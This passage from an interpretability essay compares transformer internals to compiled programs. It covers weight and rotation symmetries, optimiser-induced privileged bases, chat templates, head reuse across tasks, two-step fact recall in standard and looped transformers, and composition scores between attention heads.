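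An MLP layer computes $W_2 \, \phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\phi$ is the layer's nonlinear function, known as its activation function. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which puts the entries of a vector in a different order. Replace $W_1$ by $P W_1$, $b_1$ by $P b_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2 P^T$. Since $\phi$ treats every neuron alike, it doesn't matter whether the reordering comes before or after it, and

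$$W_2 P^T \phi(P W_1 x + P b_1) = W_2 P^T P \, \phi(W_1 x + b_1) = W_2 \, \phi(W_1 x + b_1).$$

A layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million equivalent orders. Some activation functions also allow weights to be rescaled. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

The arbitrary order of neurons causes little trouble for someone studying a single network. Linkers can also place functions in almost any order, and reverse engineers can still follow the calls because each one contains the right address. The order becomes a problem when researchers compare two networks, since neuron 300 in one need not correspond to neuron 300 in the other.

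The whole residual stream can be rotated without changing the network's output. Here $R$ is any fixed rotation of the stream, unrelated to token positions. We multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on the left, including the embedding matrix, which supplies the initial token vectors. We also multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by $R^T$ on the right, including the last one, which produces the token scores. The stream then starts as $Rx$ instead of $x$. A layer that used to compute $Mx$ now computes $M R^T R x$, which is the same, and if it used to add $y$ to the stream, it now adds $Ry$. Since $Rx + Ry = R(x + y)$, the stream remains a rotated copy of the original through every layer, and the last matrix undoes the rotation.

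This works only if the normalisation layers allow it. Most transformers rescale the residual vector before each attention or MLP layer. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation doesn't change because it depends only on the vector's length. RMSNorm often also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, and those scales have to be multiplied into the matrices that follow before the rotation is applied.

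With the older LayerNorm, rotating a vector before normalizing it can give a different result from rotating it afterwards, because LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. For example, LayerNorm subtracts 3.5 from each coordinate of (3, 4) and rescales the result to (−1, 1), which a quarter turn anticlockwise takes to (−1, −1). If the turn comes first, it takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which LayerNorm takes to (−1, 1). *SliceGPT* (2024) avoids this problem by moving the subtraction into the preceding matrices and the scales into the following ones. This leaves RMSNorm, so an equivalent version of the network can be rotated freely.

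*ARO* (2026) stresses that the same rotation must apply to the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix. The layers of one network therefore share a coordinate system, but the network's function does not determine which one. The layers might also share a standard format for passing information. The symmetry is not evidence against this, because rotating everything together would preserve the format.

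Engineers already rotate large models. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a network to remove unusually large activations, so that it can run with four-bit numbers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied random rotations to a trained model with 200 million parameters. The loss, a measure of prediction error, barely changed from about 3.02. Separate training runs may also differ by a rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports nearly random rotations between independently trained small transformers.

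### What favours some coordinates anyway

Rotating values before an activation function generally gives a different result from rotating them afterward. Suppose two neurons receive the values (1, −1) and the activation function replaces negative values with zero. The function gives (1, 0), which a quarter turn takes to (0, 1). Turning first gives (1, 1), which the function leaves unchanged. Individual neurons are therefore a privileged basis inside an MLP layer, as Olah argued in the comparison with bytes. Training can reorder them without changing what the layer computes, but replacing them with arbitrary mixtures would in general change it.

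Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers took values up to 20 times larger than any other. For some years, researchers had expected the stream's coordinates to be arbitrary because it has no activation function of its own. But if features lay along random directions, a strong feature would spread over all the coordinates instead of concentrating in one.

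Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also found such outliers in their 200-million-parameter model, typically in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in each layer. To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, they used kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are common. The kurtosis of the residual vectors was far above 3, but it dropped almost exactly to 3 when they randomly rotated the coordinates.

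They then tested whether LayerNorm was the cause, since it treats the coordinates unequally. But when they trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that treats them equally, its activations were, if anything, slightly more extreme. Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, they trained a model in which every layer read and wrote through its own random rotation. It performed as well as the ordinary model, and its residual stream had no outliers, so transformers evidently don't need special coordinates.

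That left the optimiser, Adam, which turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. If one weight's gradient stays near 1 and another's near 0.01, gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far, while Adam moves both by about the same amount. Because Adam scales each weight separately, it gives different results in rotated coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that Adam was the cause but had not tested this directly.

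Caples and Neuhaus (2024) ran that test in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, which treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Switching optimisers changes many things at once, but *From Attention to Activation* (2024) made a narrower change. It kept Adam but computed its running averages in rotated coordinates, which nearly eliminated the outliers.

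However, an outlier coordinate does not necessarily hold a meaningful variable. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) looked for meaning more directly, by running 627 sentences through pairs of models and matching each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of the other. Between Pythia-160M, a small research model, and the others, the matched coordinates had an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The correlation was higher before rotation for every pair. Single coordinates also tracked linguistic properties such as grammatical correctness slightly better before rotation than after. In every comparison, however, the best rotation found did much better than the original coordinates.

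The preference grew mostly during training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random initialization and data order, the average advantage over a random rotation rose from 0.003, which was not statistically significant, to 0.014. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimizer is one possible cause. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, and with Adam, some residual coordinates might come to behave like the few neurons that contribute most to them.

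Even a much stronger preference for features that line up with coordinates would not amount to a calling convention. A calling convention assigns values to specific places, as the System V ABI assigns the first argument to rdi. Adam applies the same formula to every coordinate, so it can favour features that line up with some coordinate, but it does not favour coordinate 5 over coordinate 700 for any particular feature.

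### The vocabulary and the chat template

A language model does have fixed interfaces with software that was not trained alongside it. The most rigid is the vocabulary, a numbered list of tokens that developers normally settle before training. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the list. The model's embedding matrix and last matrix both follow this numbering, and the software that runs the model uses the same list to turn each output number back into text. Swapping two entries in the tokenizer's list without changing the weights would give the model the wrong vector for both tokens.

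The freedom to rotate the residual stream therefore ends at the vocabulary, which gives an analyst something fixed to work from. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, with one column per token. Leaving normalisation and position encoding aside, the matrix

$$W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$$

contains a head's score for every pair of tokens in a model with a single attention layer. The rotation cancels out of this product, and so does the matrix $A$ from the earlier example. This is why researchers could find the "keep … in bay" bug by reading weights: they followed the head's two matrices all the way to tokens at both ends. A reverse engineer who starts from a call to MessageBoxA also works inwards from a name that outside code requires. In a deeper model, most heads read vectors that earlier layers have already changed, so the vocabulary is a less direct guide to what they do.

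Chat models have another fixed interface, the chat template. Developers train these models further on conversations, each written out as one continuous text with markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends. These markers are often special entries in the vocabulary. Any program that runs the model has to lay out conversations in the same way and stop generating when it reaches the end-of-turn marker. A model that can use tools such as a search engine also has to write its requests in a format that an ordinary program can parse.

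Templates differ between model families, much as calling conventions differ between Windows and Linux, but using the wrong template is less disruptive. A function that reads its argument from the wrong register computes with whatever value is there, and the program may crash. A chat model with the wrong template still receives valid tokens and produces text, but it may answer less well or continue past the end of its turn.

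## Do trained networks have function boundaries?

A function's instructions usually lie together in one place, they do one job, and code anywhere in the program can call them. The function f from the worked example takes up 14 bytes, adds b to g's result, and works the same way however many callers it has. Parts of a trained network would need at least some of these properties to count as functions in this sense.

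Layers, heads and neurons have clear boundaries, so nobody has to detect them the way reverse engineers detect functions in a stripped binary. But designers fix their number and size before training. The heads in a typical transformer layer are all the same size, whereas a compiled function is as long as its task requires. A head is therefore like a function only if training happens to fit one computation into it.

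### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for boundaries that need not follow the architecture. They trained a transformer with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer, then split its 24 non-embedding weight matrices into rank-one pieces. A rank-one matrix has the form $u v^T$ and maps a vector $x$ to $u$ multiplied by the number $v^T x$. Its output therefore depends only on the component of $x$ along $v$ and always lies along $u$.

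A matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a set of pieces of which only a few matter for any given token. A second network, trained alongside the pieces, estimates how much each one matters at each position. The method then removes the supposedly unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, and adjusts both the pieces and the second network until the model's predictions stay close to the original. It tries random combinations of removals and also searches for the combinations that do the most damage. Removing all the pieces at once would be a weaker test, because two pieces that cancel each other out can be removed together harmlessly but not separately.

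The procedure produced about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. The researchers also repeated it with limits from half to four times the original number of pieces, and each run used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. This is encouraging, because if the number of boundaries grew whenever the analyst raised the limit, they would probably come from the tool and not from the network.

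The pieces still only approximate the original model. The original had a loss of 2.71. With only the pieces marked as mattering at each position, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training compute. A longer search for damaging combinations also found some that made the predictions far worse. Pang and colleagues could score function detectors against the compiler's list of function starts. No such list exists for a network, so researchers can only test how well the pieces reproduce its behaviour.

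### One attention pattern in several heads

Many language models have a previous-token head, which attends mostly to the token just before the current one. In this model it is head 1 of layer 1 (counting from zero), which puts about 60% of its attention on that token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to piece 316 of the layer's query matrix and piece 329 of its key matrix. Both matter on more than 96% of tokens.

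The query matrix produces the queries for all six heads, so a single piece of it can affect all of them. Let $u_q^h$ be the part of the query piece's output that goes to head $h$, and $u_k^h$ the same for the key piece. The pair adds

$$(v_q^T x_i)\,\left[(u_q^h)^T R(i-j)\, u_k^h\right]\,(v_k^T x_j)$$

to head $h$'s score for positions $i$ and $j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalised residual vectors and $R(i-j)$ is the RoPE rotation. The factors outside the brackets are the same in every head. The factor in brackets depends only on the head and the distance between the tokens, and for this pair it is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Because both pieces are active almost everywhere, they direct attention to recent tokens in nearly any text.

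Five of the layer's six heads seem to take part, some of them weakly. When the researchers removed query piece 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

The heads seem to copy different information from those tokens. The researchers found that the directions the heads' OV matrices read from overlap about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. They tentatively suggest that several heads together can carry more information from the previous token than one head could. An analyst who studied only head 1 would have found the strongest part of this mechanism but missed the rest.

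The method is biased towards pieces that span heads. It counts a piece that affects six heads as one piece, so it favors combining weights that read the same direction at the same time. The experiment shows that the heads respond to a common signal, which would be easy to overlook when studying them one by one. It doesn't prove that they form a single unit, because removing six separate pieces together could have had the same effect on attention.

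Other computations are more local. Query piece 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", mainly in head 3 and less in head 5. It pairs with one key piece that responds to "it" and another that responds mostly to "there", so together the three detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". This is closer to a function with a definite place, although a verb sometimes attends by mistake to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

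### Heads with several jobs

Query piece 316 also pairs with key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, over a range that varies by head. Head 1 and query piece 316 therefore each have at least two jobs. In this layer, a pair of pieces comes closer to having one job than a head or a single piece does.

Other researchers have found the same problem by different methods. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a head in another four-layer transformer that serves several functions depending on context. Removing such a head disrupts all of them, so this shows that the head matters but not what it does. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that a few "general-purpose" heads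 in translation models helped with different grammatical phenomena, in different language pairs, by attending to different words.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces the heads with a larger set of learned attention units, each meant to do one thing. About 25% of these units drew on more than one of the original heads. So a job can be spread across several heads, as well as sharing a head with other jobs. But a single head usually does most of the work of induction, and the paper doesn't explain why some jobs have their own head.

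### Do different tasks use the same parts?

A function can serve callers that have little else in common. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives the classic evidence for something similar in a language model. It compares two tasks in GPT2-Medium, an early language model. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to continue with "Matthew". In the second, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them.

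They traced each circuit by replacing the outputs of individual heads with outputs from a different prompt and measuring the effect on the answer. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word, and late "mover" heads copy one of the candidate answers. Of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. The circuits differed mainly in the middle. In the name task, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and another head directly lowers that name's score. In the colour task, three different heads pass information about the object the question is about to the mover heads.

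GPT2-Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours. Adjusting four heads to behave more as they do in the name task raised accuracy to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. The mover heads thus behave somewhat like a shared copying function that had been receiving a poor argument in the colour task.

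Newer tests make the overlap harder to interpret. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, treating each head and each whole MLP layer as one part. With one standard extraction method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The shared parts were mostly MLP layers, which contain thousands of neurons each, so two tasks can depend on the same layer without using the same neurons. Two features of a program can similarly use code from the same large file without using the same functions.

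Circuits made of single neurons, by contrast, were specific to their tasks but changed from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 89% for heads and MLP layers. The circuits also depended on the extraction method. Two methods produced less similar circuits for the same task (an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits) than one of them produced for two different tasks (0.56). The problem with MLP layers affects Merullo and colleagues' figure of 78% less because they counted only heads, but that figure also depends on how they chose the most important heads.

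Comparing the connections between parts gives clearer evidence. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) did this in five models in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" was similar to the one for "two times one plus three". Spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words used a different circuit from calculating it, although the input was the same. Finding the first operation in an arithmetic expression and finding the innermost phrase of a sentence also used largely separate circuits, although the two problems have a similar structure. So the models reuse calculation across notations, but they don't seem to have one parsing routine for both arithmetic and grammar.

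Even a single task may not have a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the wording, complexity or subject of each task and found average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 between the versions' most important connections. In one case, a circuit from one version of a task recovered 39% of the model's performance on another version, while that version's own circuit recovered 93%. When different tasks share heads, the shared heads may not be the important ones. In Gemma-9B, *K-MSHC* (2025) found about 20% overlap between grammar and arithmetic when it included weaker heads, but very little among the strongest.

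### Looking up one fact after another

A program can compute `g(g(a))` with one copy of g, because the same instructions can run again on their own result. A standard transformer can't do this while computing a single token, because its layers run once, in order. If layer 8 looks something up, the result is available from layer 9 onwards, but layer 8 doesn't run again at that position. Attention doesn't change this, because a head reads other positions at its own depth and can't read a result from a later layer. A second lookup that uses the first one's result therefore needs suitable weights in a later layer.

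A model avoids the problem when it writes out its reasoning, because each new token goes through all the layers from the beginning. Researchers who study the limitation therefore ask the model to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to find John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then Yoko Ono. To find the layer where each name first appeared, they copied internal vectors into another prompt that led the model to describe the entity each vector represented. On questions that Llama 2 13B got right, they could first read the bridge entity at about layer 8 of 40, on average, and the answer at about layer 17. They concluded that the early layers hold the knowledge for the first step and the middle to upper layers hold the knowledge for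 the second.

They then tested questions that a model got wrong although it could recall both facts. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and let the computation continue from there. Depending on the model, this could correct between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, so the earlier layers could evidently use the result once it reached them. However, the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 40-layer model has hundreds of pairs, so some of the corrections may be luck.

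Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) write in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* that if only the shallow layers store the fact that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono, the deeper layers can't access it. A standard transformer therefore has to store the fact twice to be able to use it in either step of a two-step inference.

Training does not reliably produce the second copy. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and many two-step questions. They kept 5% of the facts out of all the two-step training questions, so the model learned these only in isolation. They tested the model on new questions that used such facts in the first step, the second step or both. They also tested a version in which the top four layers had the same weights as the bottom four.

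| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also seen in two-step questions | Also seen in two-step questions | Perfect | 100% |
| Seen only in isolation | Also seen in two-step questions | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Also seen in two-step questions | Seen only in isolation | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only in isolation | Seen only in isolation | Near chance | 84% |

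The standard model failed whenever the second step needed a fact that it had learned only in isolation. Zhang and colleagues argue that the upper layers never learn to look up such a fact, because the lower layers already find the answer during training and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. When the researchers trained just the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as internal vectors, accuracy improved substantially, even though the training included no additional two-step questions.

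Another explanation is that the fact is stored in the wrong form. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) stores a new fact as an answer to output, while the second step needs it as an entity to reason about. Facts stored as entities combined more often than the model's own knowledge did. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) takes a related approach, adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself so that its form as the result of the first step matches its form as the input to the second. In software terms, the function may exist where the model needs it but take its argument in a different form. The explanations are compatible, and sharing weights between layers doesn't distinguish them because it addresses both problems.

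Larger models still have this limitation. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested transformers on simple two-step questions about birth years. Only those with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did better than guessing, and they scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested much larger models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with written reasoning switched off. The models correctly answered 37–64% of two-step questions from memory and at most 12% of four-step ones, although they had learned every fact involved.

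The same models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps when the prompt contained the facts, under invented names. This fits the idea that stored facts are tied to particular layers. Heads at any depth can attend to the prompt, so a model needs suitable heads in several layers but doesn't need to store several copies of each fact.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times, so each pass can use the same stored copy of a fact. Kohli and colleagues compared a four-layer block run twice with an ordinary eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation. On questions that combined two facts learned only in isolation, the eight-layer model never scored above zero, however long it trained. It often found the bridge entity, which links the two facts, but couldn't take the second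 step. The looped model did learn to answer these questions, but only long after it had memorised its training data.

Sharing weights also affects how the model represents intermediate results. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's vector at the start of the upper half with the vector for the same entity just after the first layer. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. The looped model's layers have to process both words from the prompt and their own earlier results, so they need the two in a similar form.

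Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, tested whether the looped computation depends on these intermediate results. They used a looped model released by Kohli and colleagues and asked it questions, some of which took ten or more steps. The bridge entities became readable in the order of the chain. When the researchers replaced the part of a vector that represented one entity with the part for another, the later entities and the final answer changed to match. When the replacement came from a question that had reached the same entity by a different relation, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases. A function behaves in much the same way, because its result depends on its argument, whichever caller supplied it.

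Looping helps a model combine what it has stored, but doesn't increase the number of facts it can store. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing down any steps. On the longest expressions, a model with three layers run four times scored 92.2%, while one with 12 separate layers scored 34.8%. When they measured how many facts models could store, they found about two bits per parameter with or without looping.

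The researchers also trained two larger language models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and four passes through the layers. Unlike a program, these models can't run their loop indefinitely. On a set of olympiad problems, the reasoning version of the larger model scored 76% after four passes but 39% after eight.

### Does a network inline everything?

Magin was partly right that a network would not keep its functions separate, but networks do reuse some computations. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the same head can copy names anywhere in a text. Different tasks can also use the same heads, such as the mover heads in GPT2-Medium.

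The comparison with inlining fits best when a network repeats an operation in different layers. A compiler that inlines `g` in `g(g(a))` writes out `g`'s body twice. Similarly, a standard transformer that does the same lookup twice in sequence needs a separate set of weights for each lookup. A looped transformer reuses the same weights for both.

Inlined copies are still easier to deal with, because they all come from the same source code and do the same job, though they may look different after optimisation. Training has no original to copy from. In Zhang and colleagues' standard model, the upper layers could use only the facts that training had required in the second step, as if a compiler had inlined a lookup table and left out every entry not requested during testing.

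Correcting one copy of a fact in a network may not be enough, just as patching one copy of a function that GCC has inlined may not be. Correcting a fact in a transformer's early layers might leave an old version in the later ones, so the model could answer a direct question correctly but still use the old fact in the second step of a multi-step question.

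## Do the parts of a network pass information in a standard way?

An analyst who reaches the call to g in the worked example knows, before reading g, that its argument is in rdi and its result will be in rax. The equivalent in a network would be a known place in the residual stream for each kind of value, such as one direction for a token's position and another for whether a noun is plural. Many heads and neurons would have to use that place, because a direction that only two heads use is more like the private calling conventions that compilers use with fastcc. Other networks would also have to use the same places, or the analyst would have to find them again for every network.

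### How one head feeds another

An attention head passes information to later heads by adding a vector to the residual stream, since it can't call them the way one function calls another. Later heads respond to whatever part of that vector their own matrices extract. Elhage and colleagues described three ways this can happen in their 2021 paper on transformer circuits.

Let $W$ be the earlier head's OV matrix. At position $j$, this head adds $W u_j$ to the stream, where $u_j$ is the weighted average of the vectors it attended to. Let $S$ and $V$ be the later head's QK and OV matrices. The later head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^T S x_j$. The earlier head's contribution to $x_j$ adds $x_i^T S W u_j$ to this score, and its contribution to $x_i$ adds $u_i^T W^T S x_j$. The later head can also copy the earlier head's output to another position, multiplying it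 by $V$ to give $V W u_j$.

| Route | Product | What the earlier head influences | Example in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | $SW$ | How much attention position $j$ receives | Previous-token head to induction head |
| Queries | $S^T W$ | Where position $i$ looks | Inhibition head to mover head |
| Values | $VW$ | What the later head copies from position $j$ | Duplicate-token head to inhibition head |

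Induction depends on the key route. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. At "Lovelace", the previous-token head has recorded that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "Lovelace" and makes it more likely to be predicted next.

The other two examples come from the name task, in which inhibition heads steer mover heads away from the repeated name. A duplicate-token head marks the second mention of that name as a repetition. An inhibition head then copies the mark to the end of the sentence, where it changes the mover head's query.

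### Measuring a connection from the weights

Elhage and colleagues also proposed a score for how well a writer's matrix $W$ matches a reader's matrix $R$:

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|}.$$

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For the three routes, $R$ is $S$, $S^T$ or $V$. The score is 0 if nothing the writer adds affects the reader. It reaches 1 only if the writer uses a single direction and the reader responds to exactly that direction.

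Take a residual stream with two dimensions and a writer that uses the first twice as strongly as the second:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|W\| = \sqrt{5}.$$

| Reader | $RW$ | $C$ | $C^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only, $R = (1 \;\; 0)$ | $(2 \;\; 0)$ | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| Second coordinate only, $R = (0 \;\; 1)$ | $(0 \;\; 1)$ | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Both equally, $R$ = the identity matrix | $W$ | 0.71 | 0.5 |

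The two values of $C^2$ for single coordinates add up to 1 because each is the share of the writer's squared weight along one axis. For any $d$ perpendicular axes in $d$ dimensions, the $d$ values also add up to 1. A reader with a random direction is equally likely to point along any of these axes, so its average $C^2$, the chance level, is exactly $1/d$. Wang (2026) proves in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that this chance level also holds for readers and writers that use many directions. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, it corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

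The last reader in the table receives everything the writer adds, yet its score is exactly at chance. So $C$ measures how selectively two parts match, not how much information passes between them. An advantage of $C$ is that rotating the whole residual stream doesn't change it, because the rotation cancels in $RW$.

### Narrow channels in GPT-2 small

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) first tried the score on pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

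They then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 rank-one pieces, with input directions perpendicular to one another and output directions perpendicular to one another. This made the connections much clearer. In one inhibition head, a single piece matched the mover head far better than the other 63, scoring five standard deviations above their average. The duplicate-token head reached the inhibition heads mainly through two pieces. These channels therefore had only one or two dimensions in a 768-dimensional stream. But the key route from the previous-token head to an induction head had no dominant piece.

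To test whether the model used these channels, Merullo and colleagues removed pieces from the weights. They measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing the best-matched piece from one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, but had little effect in one of the four heads. When they instead kept only one piece in each inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 with the best-matched pieces and to 0.04 with each head's strongest piece. An analyst who searched only the direction a head writes most strongly would therefore have missed the channel.

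They also replaced an inhibition head's output with chosen points along its channel. Points on one side made the mover head avoid the first name, and points on the other side the second, whatever the names were, so the channel carries something like an index into a list. Swapping the channel's contents between prompts removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the correct name but switched the answer in only 35% of cases.

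The index separates items less clearly as lists get longer. In another task, the model read a list of objects, then a shuffled copy with one missing, and had to name the missing object. Moving a single head's output along its line could direct the mover head only to the first or last object. Setting the channels of three heads together gave each object its own region of a three-dimensional space, but the regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects. Setting the channels to the region for the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model scored with four.

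These channels hold one kind of value where an analyst can find and change it. But three inhibition heads that do similar work write along three different directions, whereas a calling convention would make them share one. The researchers also needed to know the circuit beforehand. When they looked for new connections to the mover head, they found a strong one from a head that nobody had linked to it. They had to run the model on ordinary text to guess what this connection carried, and steering along it had slight and inconsistent effects.

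### A map of every connection

Wang applied the score to whole models instead of known circuits. The analysis covered every head and MLP neuron, along with the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. Wang compared each head pair's score with the scores the pair would get if one head's directions were rotated at random. Averaged over the three routes, between 70% and 89% of head pairs in each model scored more than two standard deviations from chance. In randomly initialised models, only about 5% did, as expected.

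Many of these pairs scored below chance, so the later head responds less than a random reader would to what the earlier head writes:

| Route | GPT-2 small: above chance | GPT-2 small: below chance | Pythia-6.9B: above chance | Pythia-6.9B: below chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 55% | 34% | 84% | 4% |
| Queries | 61% | 27% | 50% | 10% |
| Values | 25% | 65% | 31% | 50% |

On the value route, scores below chance were more common than scores above it in all seven models. In the two Pythia models that Wang followed through training, the matches appeared within the first thousand steps and most of the mismatches developed later. The heads seem to learn to avoid interfering with each other, much as a compiler keeps two values in different registers if it needs both at once. Wang leaves open why this happens mostly on the value route. The key and query scores for the Pythia models are approximate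 because the formula omits the RoPE rotation between the query and key matrices.

Wang used the same score on GPT-2 small as Merullo and colleagues but got less noisy results, partly because Wang judged each pair against typical pairs with the same route and the same number of layers between them. By that standard, 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections stood out. The previous-token head was the best-matched writer on the key route for every induction head, although Merullo and colleagues had found no dominant piece there. Both results make sense if this channel is wide. One number is enough to signal which of two names to avoid, but the previous-token head has to identify any of about 50,000 tokens.

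A standard clustering algorithm divided GPT-2 small's heads into five groups according to these connections. One group, of 30 heads, contained all five heads that Wang had identified as induction heads from their behaviour. To test this group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original tokens. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of this advantage. Doing the same to random groups with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9%. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so the group also contains other heads that help with copying or can take over some of it.

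The grouping is less precise in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, the corresponding group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads. Fixing it removed 97.1% of the copying advantage, compared with 2.9% for the same number of heads from outside the group, but a group that includes almost half the heads is not very specific. In GPT-Neo, fixing random groups of outside heads removed 63.5% of the advantage, so the test did little to distinguish the group from other heads.

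Computing such a map on a single consumer graphics card took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B. The closest thing in software is a disassembler's list of cross-references, showing which functions call which. The map is weaker evidence because it contains connections that the weights allow, whether or not the model uses them on a particular text. It also doesn't identify what passes along them.

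### Directions that many parts share

Most scores could also be far from chance in a network where every pair of heads had its own private channel. A convention would require many parts to use the same directions, and the map contains some evidence that they do. In GPT-2 small, heads and neurons in every layer match the embedding matrix better than chance, so the directions that first represent a token remain useful throughout the network. Most heads in the first two layers are ones that many later heads read from. In Bushnaq and colleagues' experiment, five heads responded to one common signal for recent tokens, which also suggests that parts share directions.

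Wang also looked for directions shared across all heads. The method adds up how strongly each direction matches every head's query, key, value and output matrices and the matrices at the model's input and output. From the ten most widely used directions, Wang chose the two that carried the most information about position relative to information about tokens, because induction depends on position. Deleting these two directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the output removed 82–96% of the copying advantage in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%.

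The deletion also made ordinary text prediction worse. The last two columns show the effect of deleting the two directions along which the middle layer's activations varied most. Losses are in nats, the usual unit for losses computed with natural logarithms.

| Model | Copying lost, shared directions | Rise in text loss | Copying lost, most variable directions | Rise in text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
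| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

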